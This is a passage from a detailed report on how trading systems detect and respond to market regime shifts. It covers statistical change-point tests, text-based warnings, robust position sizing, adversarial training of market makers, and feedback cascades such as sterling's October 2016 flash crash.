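Here x is the list of today's moves, μ their usual averages and Σ the table of their variances and covariances. For two assets whose moves are a and b standard deviations from average, with correlation ρ, this becomes

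D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

D² can be large when two markets break their usual relationship, even if neither move is extreme. If shares and the dollar both fall by two standard deviations and their usual correlation is −0.5, D² is 12 ÷ 0.75 = 16. The same moves would give 4 ÷ 0.75 = 5.33 if the usual correlation were +0.5. For normally distributed moves, a value above 16 should occur about once in 3,000 days, or 12 years of trading, and a value above 5.33 about once every 14 days.

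The test works only when moves are large. If both assets fall by half a standard deviation, D² is only 1, which is ordinary, even though the assets have stopped following their usual relationship in the same way. A program that tests each day separately can therefore miss a change in correlation during a quiet week. The test also depends on Σ, which is hard to estimate from a short history when it covers dozens of currencies, shares and bonds. If the estimate comes from unusually calm weeks, almost any busy day will look abnormal.

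Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two whole samples, such as the past year and the past month. It uses a formula called a kernel to score how similar any two observations are, from 1 for identical values down to nearly 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero, apart from chance. If exchange-rate changes always average zero but their standard deviation triples from 1 to 3, then with the kernel e^(−(x − y)²/2), MMD² is 0.577 + 0.229 − 0.603, or about 0.20. The test detects a change in volatility that comparing the average exchange-rate changes would miss. With a suitable kernel and enough data, it can detect any difference between two distributions, but it gives little information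 about what has changed, and the new sample takes time to collect.

The choice of old sample, or reference, also matters. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* describes how a detector can miss a change if its reference rolls forward with time. Once the reference and the recent window both contain only data from after the change, the expected difference between them is zero, and a detector that keeps no earlier evidence may never raise an alarm. The review also describes a detector by Wei and Xie that combines kernels with the CUSUM idea and compares recent windows with a historical reference sample. A fixed reference doesn't roll past the change, but gradually goes out of date.

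### Monitoring the model's own errors

The firm can monitor its forecast errors, the differences between what happened and what the model predicted, rather than the model's inputs, which can change without harming the model or look normal while it fails. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) of these errors detects a change in P(y|x), the link between inputs and outcomes, and no one has to specify which relationship broke.

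Error monitoring involves a delay because each prediction can be checked only after its outcome is known. A forecast for the next month can be checked only after a month. An execution algorithm predicts the cost of each small order, and these predictions can be checked every minute or so, so ten observations may take ten minutes. Error monitoring therefore suits execution and market-making algorithms better than slow forecasting models.

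Conformal prediction turns past errors into a range for the next outcome. To build a 90% range, the program finds the value that 90% of its recent absolute errors stayed below, then adds it to and subtracts it from the forecast. After a shift, the errors grow and too many outcomes fall outside. Adaptive conformal prediction corrects this by adjusting the tolerance α, the share of outcomes that the range may miss:

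new α = old α + γ × (target − miss)

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if not, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.02, each miss lowers α by 0.018 and each hit raises it by 0.002. One miss in ten keeps α steady. Five misses in a row take it from 0.10 to 0.01, so the program starts using 99% ranges. A sixth takes it below zero, and the range becomes infinitely wide, which amounts to admitting that the model can no longer forecast.

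A falling α or a widening range can therefore signal a shift. The method keeps the long-run share of misses close to the target even when the data shift, but it doesn't guarantee this for any particular day, and the misses on the first days after a shock can be large. A very wide range also does little to help a program choose between buying and selling.

### Warnings from news and official texts

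All these methods need market data from after the change. Text may give an earlier warning, because politicians and officials often discuss a policy before they adopt it. Policy-uncertainty indices measure the share of newspaper articles that mention the economy, government policy and uncertainty together. The indices can show that the risk of a shift has risen, for instance before an election, but not when it will come or in which direction. They can also rise because of a shock that markets have already absorbed.

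One use for such an index is to adjust the switching probabilities in a hidden Markov model. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026) does this for the Nasdaq-100, an index of US shares, using the share of conflict news in a global news database called GDELT. The probability of being in the better regime next week is

Λ(a + b × conflict share)

where Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and a and b depend on the current regime. With invented values, if a rise in conflict news lowers the sum in brackets from 3 to 1, the weekly chance of leaving the good regime rises from 5% to 27%. A version that also used the tone of the news gave unstable estimates for the exit from the bad regime, which was rare in the data.

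*Multi-Scale Markov Switching GARCH* (2026) argues that the same approach suits currency markets, with stress indicators that combine volatility, spreads and momentum. These indicators could warn of stress that builds gradually, but they may look normal before a surprise announcement.

The most detailed test of using text to detect shifts comes from the US Treasury market. *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (Yi, Mehra and colleagues, 2026) used minutes from 120 meetings of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee between 2010 and 2024, and 14 daily series on bond yields, inflation, volatility and other conditions. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each set of minutes with the previous one and labelled it a major pivot, an incremental step or no change. A statistical test then checked whether the 14 series behaved differently before and after each pivot.

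In the other direction, statistical detectors proposed dates from the market data, and the language model checked whether the minutes on either side could plausibly explain a break. The researchers compared the results with 26 known shifts in Fed policy. Precision is the share of alarms that match a listed event, and recall is the share of events found. F1 weighs the two equally, while F2 gives more weight to recall:

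F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

| Method | Events found, out of 26 | Precision | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best data-only method (repeatedly splits the data at the clearest break) | 17 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| PCMCI, data only (looks for changes in which series lead others) | 9 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Text, checked against data | 20 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Text and PCMCI combined | 23 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

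By adding market data to the text, Yi and colleagues detected three more events, including an interest-rate rise around the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, but the number of unmatched alarms rose from three to seven. They regard those seven as early signals or smaller policy moves. The main results held when they replaced Claude with another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

These scores are weak evidence about live detection. An alarm counted as correct if it came within 90 days before or after an event. Roughly 60% of all days from 2010 to 2024 fall within 90 days of an event in the study, so alarms at random dates would often land near one. Each alarm could match only one event, which makes high scores by luck less likely but still possible. The statistical check on the text also needed 90 days of data after each proposed date, and it never rejected a date.

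The study reports that text alarms most often fell on the same day as the event. But most of the event dates are those of Fed meetings, and the Fed publishes its minutes about three weeks after each meeting, so a live system reading those minutes could not have raised a same-day alarm. The language model's training data may also have included information about which meetings turned out to be important.

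The choice of events also gave text-based detection an advantage, because the list consists mainly of policy announcements. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that text cannot reveal a shift that nobody announces, and they tested only one market. A sudden tariff post is unlike a scheduled Fed meeting or its carefully worded minutes.

### Forecasting regimes in the dollar–yen rate

In *Macroeconomic Message Passing for Anticipating Foreign Exchange Regime Changes*, Blakely and Gilmore (2026) try to forecast a currency's regime instead of detecting it afterwards. They define four regimes for the dollar–yen rate using volatility and the efficiency ratio, which is the net price change over a period divided by the total distance the price travelled. A rate that rises 1 yen in a straight line has a ratio of 1, while a rate that moves a total of 10 yen up and down to end 1 yen higher has a ratio of 0.1.

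Every hour, the program predicts which regime will be most common over the next 72 hours. It uses a Tsetlin machine, which learns rules built from yes-or-no conditions, such as "volatility is not rising and bond yields are not rising". The rules then vote on the prediction. The graph version links conditions in several markets, so a rule about the yen can depend on the results of other rules for US and Japanese bonds, oil, or the euro–dollar and Australian dollar–yen rates. The rules are easier to inspect than the weights of a neural network.

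The researchers trained on the first 60% of the hourly data and tested on the rest. The table shows how often each method recognised each regime, and the last column is the unweighted average of the four figures.

| Method | Stagnant | Steady trend | Choppy | Volatile trend | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Tsetlin machine | 80.5% | 48.2% | 71.9% | 11.2% | 53.0% |
| Same, without other markets | 66.2% | 9.9% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 34.7% |
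| Hidden Markov model | 30.5% | 14.6% | 49.3% | 57.1% | 37.9% |
| Generalised linear model | 80.7% | 0.9% | 61.7% | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| Repeat the previous regime | 89.8% | 4.3% | 36.9% | 8.3% | 34.8% |

The graph Tsetlin machine does best on this average, and data from other markets help a lot. The version without those data still had a measure of surprising US news, but it recognised no volatile trends. This suggests that the news measure was of little use without information on how bonds and other currencies had responded.

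Volatile trends matter most after a political shock, but the full model detected only 11% of them. The hidden Markov model detected 57%, although it was poor at recognising the stagnant regime. Only 385 of the roughly 38,000 hours in the test data are labelled as volatile trends. Neighbouring hours share most of the same 72-hour window, so those 385 may come from only a handful of episodes, which would be too few to rank the methods with confidence.

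Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide. Blakely and Gilmore report 70.7% for the graph Tsetlin machine and 72.0% for the much simpler linear model. But about 87% of the test hours were stagnant, so a program that always predicted "stagnant" would have been more accurate than both. The published totals are also inconsistent with the results for each regime. The average of those results, weighted by the number of hours, is about 77% for the graph Tsetlin machine and 81% for repeating the previous regime.

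The study selected the best of 100 random settings by their results on the test data, so its scores are probably too high. It also did not test whether the forecasts would have made money. It is weak evidence that a program can anticipate a political shock in a currency market.

### Delay, false alarms and the first loss

Detecting a shift sooner requires tolerating more false alarms or using better data. For the two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5, a standard approximation shows how the threshold h affects detection delay and the frequency of false alarms. The last two columns add an invented example in which a real shift of one standard deviation occurs every five years. Each day of delay costs 0.5% of capital, and each false alarm costs either 0.1% or 1%.

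| h | Days between false alarms | Days to detect the shift | Yearly cost if a false alarm costs 0.1% | Yearly cost if a false alarm costs 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 169 | 8.3 | 0.98% | 2.31% |
| 5 | 469 | 10.3 | 1.09% | 1.57% |
| 6 | 1,287 | 12.3 | 1.25% | 1.43% |

Raising the threshold h by one makes false alarms nearly three times rarer but delays detection by about two more days. The right threshold therefore depends on how a firm should respond to an alarm, which the next section covers. It should be higher for a firm that pays heavily to close and reopen positions than for one that loses little by pausing.

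Engelund (2026), in *Regime Detection in Latent Factor Models*, treats detection as a choice of when to act. The right time depends on both the probability of a new regime and the harm that a false alarm, a delay or a wrong diagnosis would do. In simulations, a procedure that weighed all three harms could outperform simpler rules. Blakely and Gilmore likewise assign a separate penalty to each mistake by a trend-following program. The penalty for predicting a trend is 10 points in a choppy market but only 1 in a stagnant market, because other rules would stop most of the trades there.

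In simulations with extreme values and some corrupted data, *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) finds that the delay in detecting a shift falls quickly as the shift gets larger, then levels off at around one observation. A detector that checks prices every second gets that observation sooner than one that checks them daily, so it can react earlier, but it also faces more noise and has far more chances to give a false alarm.

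*Diffusion-Based Hypothesis Testing and Change-Point Detection* (2025) explains that most useful detection rules need to gather evidence for some time after a change. A faster detector still can't get evidence from before the change. If a government prepares a decision in secret, earlier prices may contain no trace of it. In that case, the firm takes its first loss on the same unusual price that gives the detector its first evidence.

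Evidence from share prices suggests that the timing of a shift is hard to predict. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) divided the history of ten share indices from 2000 to 2025 into calm and crisis periods. A program told the two apart with a score of 0.93, where 0 means guessing and 1 means no errors. The score was high partly because volatility helped to define the periods and was also one of the program's inputs.

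Poudel then asked whether anyone could predict how much a model's performance would change in the next two years:

change in error rate = (future share of crisis days − past share) × (error rate in crises − error rate in calm)

A measure calculated using the actual future share of crisis days had a correlation of 0.73 with the size of the change, which is unsurprising because both include the difference between the future and past shares. When the measure was calculated using only the eight years of data before each test, the correlation fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The training data therefore gave no useful indication of how common crises would be.

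A detector that used only the exchange rate would have had almost no evidence of a shift in the 44 seconds between the Swiss National Bank's announcement of January 2015 and the franc's jump. A detector that monitored the order book might have noticed the large bids for euros disappearing before the announcement, but it would have had to act on their absence at once.

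## How trading systems can adjust to a shift

Once a firm suspects the market has changed, the quickest response is to trade less. It can cut its positions, stop trading, or hand over to a simpler program. Changing the weights on a set of models or retraining on recent data takes longer. A firm can also prepare for a shift by training its programs on bad cases.

### How far to cut a position

Suppose a model predicts a daily return of μ from holding a currency whose daily volatility is σ. A standard way to choose the position w, as a multiple of capital, is to maximise

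w × μ − (η/2) × w² × σ²

where η describes how strongly the firm dislikes risk. The best position is μ ÷ (ησ²). Now suppose μ may be wrong by up to ε in either direction. In the worst case, the firm earns ε less on every unit it holds, so it subtracts ε × |w| before maximising. The best position becomes

w = max(|μ| − ε, 0) ÷ (ησ²), in the direction of μ

If μ is 0.05% and ε is 0.03%, the position falls by 60%. If ε is 0.06%, the currency might move against the firm on average, so the firm does not trade. The table shows positions as multiples of capital when η is 25.

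| Possible error (ε) | Daily volatility 0.4% | Daily volatility 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.03% | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.06% | 0 | 0 |

When volatility triples, this formula cuts the position to a ninth of its size, while the volatility-targeting rule described earlier cuts it to a third. The formula cuts more because it assumes that the expected return stays the same as risk rises.

If the forecast was right, cutting the position from 1.25 to 0.5 gives up 60% of the expected profit. If the true return is only 0.02%, the smaller position is still worth holding, but the larger one is worse than not trading once the firm accounts for risk. If the relationship has reversed and the true return is −0.05%, the forecast is wrong by 0.10 percentage points, far more than the firm allowed for. The smaller position then loses money too, though 60% less than the larger one.

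A natural choice for ε is the standard error of the estimated return, which is σ ÷ √n for n days of data. With 250 days of data and daily volatility of 0.4%, the standard error is 0.025%. A firm that uses only data from after the shock needs 64 days to bring its standard error down to 0.05% if volatility is still 0.4%, and 576 days if volatility is 1.2%. The unusual pattern of 2025 lasted about 50 trading days, so a firm that waited for this level of precision would have missed all of it. To trade sooner, the firm must rely partly on old data.

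Small errors matter more when a program trades several currencies. *DeePM* (Wood, Roberts and Zohren, 2026) cites an old criticism that this kind of optimisation magnifies errors in the estimates. Suppose two currencies have equal volatility, a correlation of 0.95 and forecast returns of 0.05% each. A program using the formula without ε buys equal amounts of both. If the first forecast rises to 0.06%, the program buys five times as much of the first currency and sells the second.

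Distributionally robust optimisation applies the same caution to the whole distribution of outcomes. It looks for the trading rule with the best result under the worst distribution Q that is close to the observed distribution P:

maximise, over trading rules, the lowest E_Q[profit] for any Q near P

The formula with ε is a simple case in which Q can differ from P only in its average return. The firm has to choose how far Q can be from P, just as it had to choose ε.

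### Skipping trades on the euro–dollar rate

A program can also keep its usual position size but skip trades that look unfavourable. Dierckx, Davis and Schoutens (2022), in *Trading the FX volatility risk premium with machine learning and alternative data*, tested this at KU Leuven in Belgium. Their starting point was a strategy that sells a one-week straddle on the euro–dollar rate every weekday. A straddle combines an option to buy with an option to sell, both at about the current rate. The seller hedges daily and makes money if the rate moves less than the option prices implied. On any one day,

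seller's profit ≈ fall in the options' value as time passes − ½ × gamma × (change in the rate)²

where gamma measures how quickly the required hedge changes. Because the change is squared, a 2% move costs as much as sixteen moves of 0.5%, so avoiding a few bad weeks is valuable.

The researchers predicted bad trades with random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They trained each forest on five years of data and used it for the following year. One forest used market data, such as volatility and the strategy's recent results. Another added measures from Reuters news, such as the share of articles about the ECB or the Fed. The more cautious version of the strategy sold a straddle only when the predicted chance of a clearly bad result was below 15%. The table covers 2010 to 2020, and its last column shows the Sharpe ratio that only the worst 5% of trades fell below.

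| When the program sells | Trades | Profitable | Worst 5% of trades fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weekday | 2,870 | 70.1% | −3.08 |
| When the market forest allows | 1,187 | 78.5% | −1.88 |
| When the news forest allows | 1,743 | 78.9% | −1.83 |
| When both allow | 1,057 | 80.2% | −1.65 |

With news data, the program traded almost 50% more often than with market data alone, and its results per trade were slightly better. When both forests had to agree, the program skipped 1,813 trades, giving up roughly 1,160 winning trades (about 64%) to avoid about 650 losing ones. That can be worthwhile for an option seller, whose losses can be much larger than the gains, but the study does not report total profit.

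Dierckx and colleagues chose the 15% threshold using data from before 2010, which makes the test more credible. However, they ignored trading costs and calculated option prices from a formula instead of actual quotes. In 2014, the forests that predicted whether a trade would make money did no better than random guessing. The test period includes the Swiss franc shock and the Brexit referendum, but they report no separate results for either.

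### Falling back when the market looks unfamiliar

*FineFT* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to detect market conditions it cannot handle. It trades cryptocurrency futures, so the evidence applies only indirectly to ordinary currencies.

The system starts with seven programs that learn by trial and error. For each training example, it mainly updates the program that best estimated the outcome, so the programs come to specialise. The researchers then divide a separate period into five types of market, by how steeply prices rose or fell, and keep the best program for each.

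For each type of market, they also trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its inputs into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. It does this well only when the inputs resemble its training data. If all five networks reconstruct recent data badly, a simple fallback rule takes over. The rule opens no new positions and closes an existing one only if it has fallen more than 5% from its peak.

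Qin and colleagues trained the system on 2022 data, tuned it on early 2023 and tested it from June to December 2023. It traded every five minutes with up to five times its capital. The table compares it with three of the 12 alternatives. EarnHFT and MacroHFT also choose among specialised programs, while Winnow gives more weight to models that have recently done well. Each cell shows the total return, followed in brackets by the largest fall from a peak.

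| System | BNB | Bitcoin | DOT | Ether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineFT | +84% (15%) | +77% (24%) | +18% (22%) | +39% (17%) |
| EarnHFT | −69% (74%) | +33% (43%) | +89% (57%) | +49% (48%) |
| MacroHFT | −50% (68%) | −26% (48%) | +220% (32%) | −75% (82%) |
| Winnow | +87% (35%) | −34% (55%) | −82% (83%) | +26% (38%) |

FineFT had the highest return only on bitcoin, but on every coin it had the smallest peak-to-trough fall of any system that made money. Winnow's results varied widely, which illustrates the risk of reweighting models by past performance. A model that did well last month may be the wrong one after a sudden reversal.

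Caution can mean missing large gains, as it did with DOT. A major redesign of the coin's network was announced during the test. FineFT made only two trades and earned 18%, while MacroHFT earned 220%. But nobody could have known in advance to use MacroHFT on DOT, and it lost money on the other three coins. An investor who split money equally among the four coins would have earned about 17% with MacroHFT and 55% with FineFT.

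The system used its fallback rule for most of the bitcoin test, and used it more as the training data aged. Without regular retraining, such a system may almost stop trading. It also checks only whether its inputs look familiar, so it can miss a change in what usually follows them. The researchers ran each test once, over seven months. They say they chose cryptocurrencies partly because detailed historical data on ordinary currencies are extremely hard to get. In smaller tests with daily prices of corn and S&P 500 futures, FineFT also beat two simpler strategies.

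### Change-point signals in trend-following models

A firm can feed an alarm into its trading model and let the model learn how to respond, instead of switching it off. Wood, Roberts and Zohren (2021), in *Slow Momentum with Fast Reversion*, did this with a trend-following neural network, which tends to buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling. Such models lose money when a trend turns. The researchers also gave the network a score for how strongly recent returns suggested a change point and an estimate of when it had happened.

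In a test on 50 futures contracts, including currencies, from 1995 to 2020, adding the signals raised the model's Sharpe ratio by a third, from 1.62 to 2.16. Most of the benefit came from taking less risk: volatility fell from 2.5% to 1.7%, while annual returns hardly changed (3.5% without the signals and 3.6% with them). These results leave out trading costs, which matter for a model that often reverses its positions.

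The detector's window had to be neither too short nor too long.

| Days of data the detector uses | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| No detector | 1.62 |
| 10 | 1.77 |
| 21 | 2.04 |
| 63 | 2.08 |
| 126 | 1.75 |
| 252 | 1.45 |

The detector made the model worse with a one-year window, because it gave too much weight to large changes far in the past. Simply following faster trends did not help either. A simple rule based on the past year's return had a Sharpe ratio of 0.94, while one based on the past month's return had a ratio of 0.48.

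In an example covering the Brexit referendum, the model with change-point signals took smaller long-term positions in sterling and relied more on short-lived reversals. This made sense in a market without a clear trend, but it is only one example, and the researchers selected it.

### Retraining when policy may reverse

A model retrained on a rolling year of data can take months to learn a new relationship and months more to drop it once it no longer holds. Giving recent data more weight shortens both delays but can make the model perform worse if the shock is brief.

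Suppose the coefficient in the invented rule from earlier jumps from −0.3 to +0.3, then jumps back after five trading days. A fast program halves the weight of old data every three days, and a slow one does so every 60 days. Each bets in proportion to its current estimate of the coefficient. The fast program bets the wrong way for three days, places no bet on the fourth and bets the right way on the fifth. When the old relationship returns, the fast program is wrong for two more days. The slow program is wrong throughout the shock but right from the sixth day. If share prices move by the same amount every day, the slow program's total overtakes the fast program's on the ninth day, even before trading costs. If the shock lasted for months, the fast program would do much better.

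The tariff pause of 9 April 2025 came a week after the tariffs were announced. A program that had just learned to bet on falling share prices would have lost money when they rebounded. But the dollar kept falling after the pause, so a program that treated the pause as the end of the shock and bought dollars would also have lost money.

Another approach is to retrain rarely and keep all the old data. *DeePM* retrains its model only every five years, each time on the full history since 1990. Between retrainings, the model responds to new conditions through its inputs, which include recent price changes. It also averages the positions of several separately trained networks. If one network's position requires buying and another's requires selling, the trades partly cancel, so the combined trading cost can never exceed the networks' average cost. Averaging offers less protection when every network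 has learned the same mistake from the same data.

### Why calm data are not enough

Poudel's work on calm and crisis periods includes an upper limit on a model's future error. In simplified form,

future error ≤ error on past data + allowance for limited data + |p − π| × (d + λ)

Here p is the chance that the next period is a crisis, and π is the share of crisis days in the training data. The term d measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how easily a program can tell the two regimes apart, and λ is the lowest combined error any single model can achieve across both.

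If the training data contain no crises, part of the penalty is unavoidable. Two kinds of crisis could call for opposite trades but follow identical calm periods. Calm data are no help in predicting which kind is coming, so any rule the model learns will be wrong for at least one of them. Poudel proves that the worst-case penalty is then proportional to p × d, however long the history. Once the data include some crises, the penalty shrinks as the sample grows.

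It shrinks slowly because neighbouring days usually belong to the same regime. Suppose that each day a calm market has a 1% chance of entering a crisis, and a crisis has a 4% chance of ending. Under Poudel's method, 2,000 days of data (about eight years) then provide only ten nearly independent blocks.

A firm could avoid the penalty by training its model on the right proportion of crisis days, but Poudel found that past data did not usefully predict that proportion for ten stock indices. The alternative is a model that performs about equally well in calm and crisis periods.

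*DeePM* takes this approach by giving extra weight to the worst periods during training. It divides history into windows, calculates the Sharpe ratio (SR) of each, and adds to its usual objective a "soft minimum":

soft minimum = −τ × ln(average of e^(−SR/τ))

A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the worst window, and a large τ weights all windows about equally. Suppose four windows have Sharpe ratios of 2, 1, 1 and −2. Their average is 0.5, but with τ = 1 the soft minimum is −0.73, and the worst window gets 89% of the weight when the program adjusts the model. Using the soft minimum is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, in which Q gives more weight to bad periods than P does.

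The researchers tested *DeePM* on 50 futures and currency contracts from 2010 to 2025. After trading costs, its risk-adjusted returns were about twice those of classical trend-following and about 50% higher than those of an earlier neural network from the same line of research. They found that the soft minimum did more than any other component to stabilise the results. But reweighting the training data cannot add events that are missing from it. If the dollar had never fallen along with share prices in that data, no choice of τ would prepare the model for that combination.

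### Training against an adversary

A simulation can include conditions that have never occurred. In *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner and Savani (2020) turned the Avellaneda–Stoikov model into a game between a market-making program and an adversary. The adversary controls the direction in which the market price drifts, how often orders arrive and how quickly they fall as the program's prices get worse. Each side gains what the other loses, and both learn by trial and error.

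When the adversary controlled only the drift, it learned to push the price down when the program held inventory and up when the program had sold more than it owned. The program learned to keep its inventory small. The table shows how programs trained in different ways performed in a simulated market without an adversary.

| Training | Average profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market | 67.0 | 12.0 |
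| Randomly chosen conditions | 66.7 | 11.8 |
| Adversary controlling all three conditions | 65.1 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary market, with a small penalty for inventory | 66.1 | 7.4 |

Adversarial training cut the standard deviation by 44% and average profit by only 3%, but a small penalty for holding inventory achieved most of the same benefit without an adversary. In Avellaneda and Stoikov's simulations, their original formula had also produced nearly the same result, although it requires the market's parameters as inputs. *Robust Market Making* (2025) extends the adversarial approach to a program that can also decline to quote.

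In *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, Yang and Xu (2026) tested whether this protection carries over to more realistic markets. In their simulations, orders arrive in bursts and each trade moves the price. They compared programs by the average of the worst 10% of outcomes in each of 19 test markets. The 2020 method beat training on random conditions in only nine of them.

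That result depends largely on whether prices rose or fell. The 2020 method won in all six markets with rising prices and lost in all five with falling prices. The randomly trained program usually ended up having sold more than it owned, which makes money when prices fall. In the eight markets without a trend, the 2020 method won in three and lost in five, mostly by small margins.

Yang and Xu then let the adversary control the bursts and the price impact too. All the programs already received their own inventory over the last 40 steps as input, but the new version passed that history through an LSTM, a neural network that processes events in order. This version outperformed the randomly trained program in 18 of the 19 markets. The LSTM may explain much of this advantage, since the randomly trained program had the same history but no LSTM.

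The 19 markets used to test the improved program also all fell within the range of conditions that the adversary could choose during training. Yang and Xu kept volatility at the same level in every simulation, as Spooner and Savani had done, so neither study shows how an adversarially trained program would cope with a sudden jump in volatility, which is one of the most common effects of a political shock.

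## How many systems reacting together amplify a price move

In a training simulation, a single adversary program sets the market conditions. In a real market, those conditions depend partly on other firms' programs, which respond to the same prices. A program that sells as the price falls can protect its owner if few others do the same. If many do, each sale lowers the price and triggers more sales, so the total fall can be far larger than the initial one.

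### Selling that causes more selling

Suppose every 1% fall in sterling triggers automatic sales of m billion pounds, from stop-loss orders, option hedging and programs that follow trends. Suppose also that each billion pounds sold lowers the price by λ per cent. If some outside event lowers sterling by 1%, the automatic sales lower it by a further λm per cent. That second fall triggers sales which lower it by (λm)² per cent, and so on. While λm is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the rounds add up to

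total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − λm)

With m = 0.4 and λ = 1, the rounds are 1%, 0.4%, 0.16% and so on, and they total 1.67%. In thin trading, λ might be 2. The rounds then shrink more slowly (1%, 0.8%, 0.64% and so on) and total 5%.

| λ (% fall per £1 billion sold) | λm, if m = 0.4 | Total fall after an initial 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.25% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.67% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5% |
| 2.4 | 0.96 | 25% |
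| 2.5 | 1 | No limit |

At λ = 2.5, every round is as large as the one before, so the fall continues until the automatic sellers have finished or new buyers arrive.

The same formula can include buyers. If bargain-hunters and dealers buy b billion pounds for every 1% fall, m is replaced by m − b. With m = 0.4, b = 0.3 and λ = 2, an initial fall of 1% grows to 1.25%. If those buyers leave, it grows to 5%, even though the amount sold for each 1% fall hasn't changed.

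Automatic sales carry no information about what a currency is worth, so the price tends to recover once they stop. A very large price move that mostly reverses within minutes is called a flash event. The formula simplifies these events by holding m and λ constant. In practice, m jumps because stop-loss orders often cluster at particular prices, and λ rises as market-making algorithms widen their quotes or withdraw.

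### When separate firms place the same orders

If programs act independently, many of their orders cancel out, because some buy while others sell. For N systems of equal size, each with orders that have a standard deviation of s, and with a correlation of ρ between any two systems,

standard deviation of the combined orders = s × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between systems | Combined orders of 100 systems, relative to one system |
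|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 71 |
| 1 | 100 |

If s is £10 million, the combined orders have a standard deviation of £100 million when the systems are independent and about £710 million when the correlation is 0.5. With λ = 1, those amounts move the price by 0.1% and 0.7%. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice by comparing two firms, more than doubles the standard deviation from its independent level. Adding more firms does little to help if their trades are correlated. The combined orders of a thousand independent systems are only 3% as large as if they all traded identically, but with a correlation of 0.5 the figure stays at 71%.

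Separate firms can trade alike because their models share data, design or supplier. This is called common-model risk, and it is one source of correlation. In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues looked for signs of it in minute-by-minute records of currency trading on EBS from 2006 and 2007. The records covered most trading between dealers in the euro–dollar, dollar–yen and euro–yen rates, and separated computers' trades from people's. Computers' trades were more correlated with one another than people's were.

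However, more algorithmic trading did not raise volatility on average. If anything, volatility was slightly lower. A simple comparison could mislead, because volatility also affects how much algorithms trade. The researchers therefore based their estimate on the algorithmic trading capacity that users had installed on EBS, which does not change from minute to minute with volatility.

A two-year average can hide a few bad days, such as 16 August 2007, when the yen jumped against the dollar at around 6 am and again at around noon in New York. Both times, computers as a group sold dollars aggressively, mostly to people. People started more trades than computers did, but their purchases and sales nearly cancelled out. After noon, people began to buy dollars, and the yen lost part of its gain. Many observers blamed the jumps on hedge funds and banks rushing to close similar bets against the yen.

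Comparing computer trades with human trades also partly compares different kinds of firm. Until shortly before the study, hedge funds could trade on EBS only by computer, and they and similar firms accounted for about half of the platform's algorithmic trading. Their trades might have been correlated even if people had entered them by hand.

### Sterling on 7 October 2016

The best-documented example of feedback in a major currency involved sterling and began just after midnight in London. The pound had already drifted down from $1.285 to just over $1.26 that week. The times and prices below come from the BIS investigation.

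| London time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:07:03 to 00:07:11 | Sterling falls from $1.2600 to $1.2494 |
| 00:07:13 | The Financial Times publishes an article about the French president's demand for tough Brexit negotiations |
| 00:07:15 | Sterling reaches $1.24, the CME pauses futures trading for ten seconds, and spreads widen sharply |
| 00:07:34 | Sterling reaches $1.20, and buy orders run out on several platforms |
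| 00:07:41 | Sterling trades at $1.1491 on Reuters Matching, almost 9% below its starting level |
| 00:08 to 00:09 | Sterling trades between $1.20 and $1.22 |
| About 00:20 | Sterling settles about 2.2% below its starting level |

Sterling had been falling for ten seconds when the newspaper article appeared, although early commentary blamed the article for the fall. The article also contained no new information. President Hollande had made the remarks at a well-attended event earlier that evening, and other news sites had already reported them in English. The BIS investigators accept that the headline may have added slightly to the fall. A headline-trading system that treated the article as fresh news would have sold sterling when it was already falling.

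During the first eight seconds, trading was heavy but orderly. Participants sold £252 million for dollars on Reuters Matching, mostly by accepting the best available bids, and spreads hardly changed. After sterling reached $1.24, gaps began to appear between the prices of successive trades. The pause in futures trading also left some market-making algorithms without a price they relied on, though the investigators could not separate its effect from that of the fall itself.

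The Bank of England had data from 12 of the most active dealers on how much sterling they might need to sell at each price. Between the starting price and the low, they could have had to sell about £3.5 billion against the dollar and the euro, more of it to hedge options than to fill client orders such as stop-losses. Participants traded just over £2 billion on Reuters Matching and the CME together in the ten minutes around the event. The selling pressure was greatest as sterling fell through $1.24, where the market began to break down, and it levelled off near the lowest prices. This fits the idea that the fall ended partly because the automatic sellers had finished.

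Some of the hedging probably came from barrier options, which start or end when the exchange rate reaches a set level. Suppose a dealer has sold a client the right to buy sterling and holds some sterling as a hedge. If the contract ends when sterling falls to $1.24, the dealer no longer needs the hedge and may sell all of it at once. A barrier can therefore concentrate sales at one price, whereas ordinary option hedging spreads them over a range of prices.

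The £3.5 billion is an upper limit for these dealers, because those who were hedging options could delay selling. It leaves out sales by retail brokers' liquidation programs. It also covers potential sales on every platform, while the £2 billion covers actual trades on only two. The comparison therefore shows that the selling pressure was large, but not what share of trading it caused.

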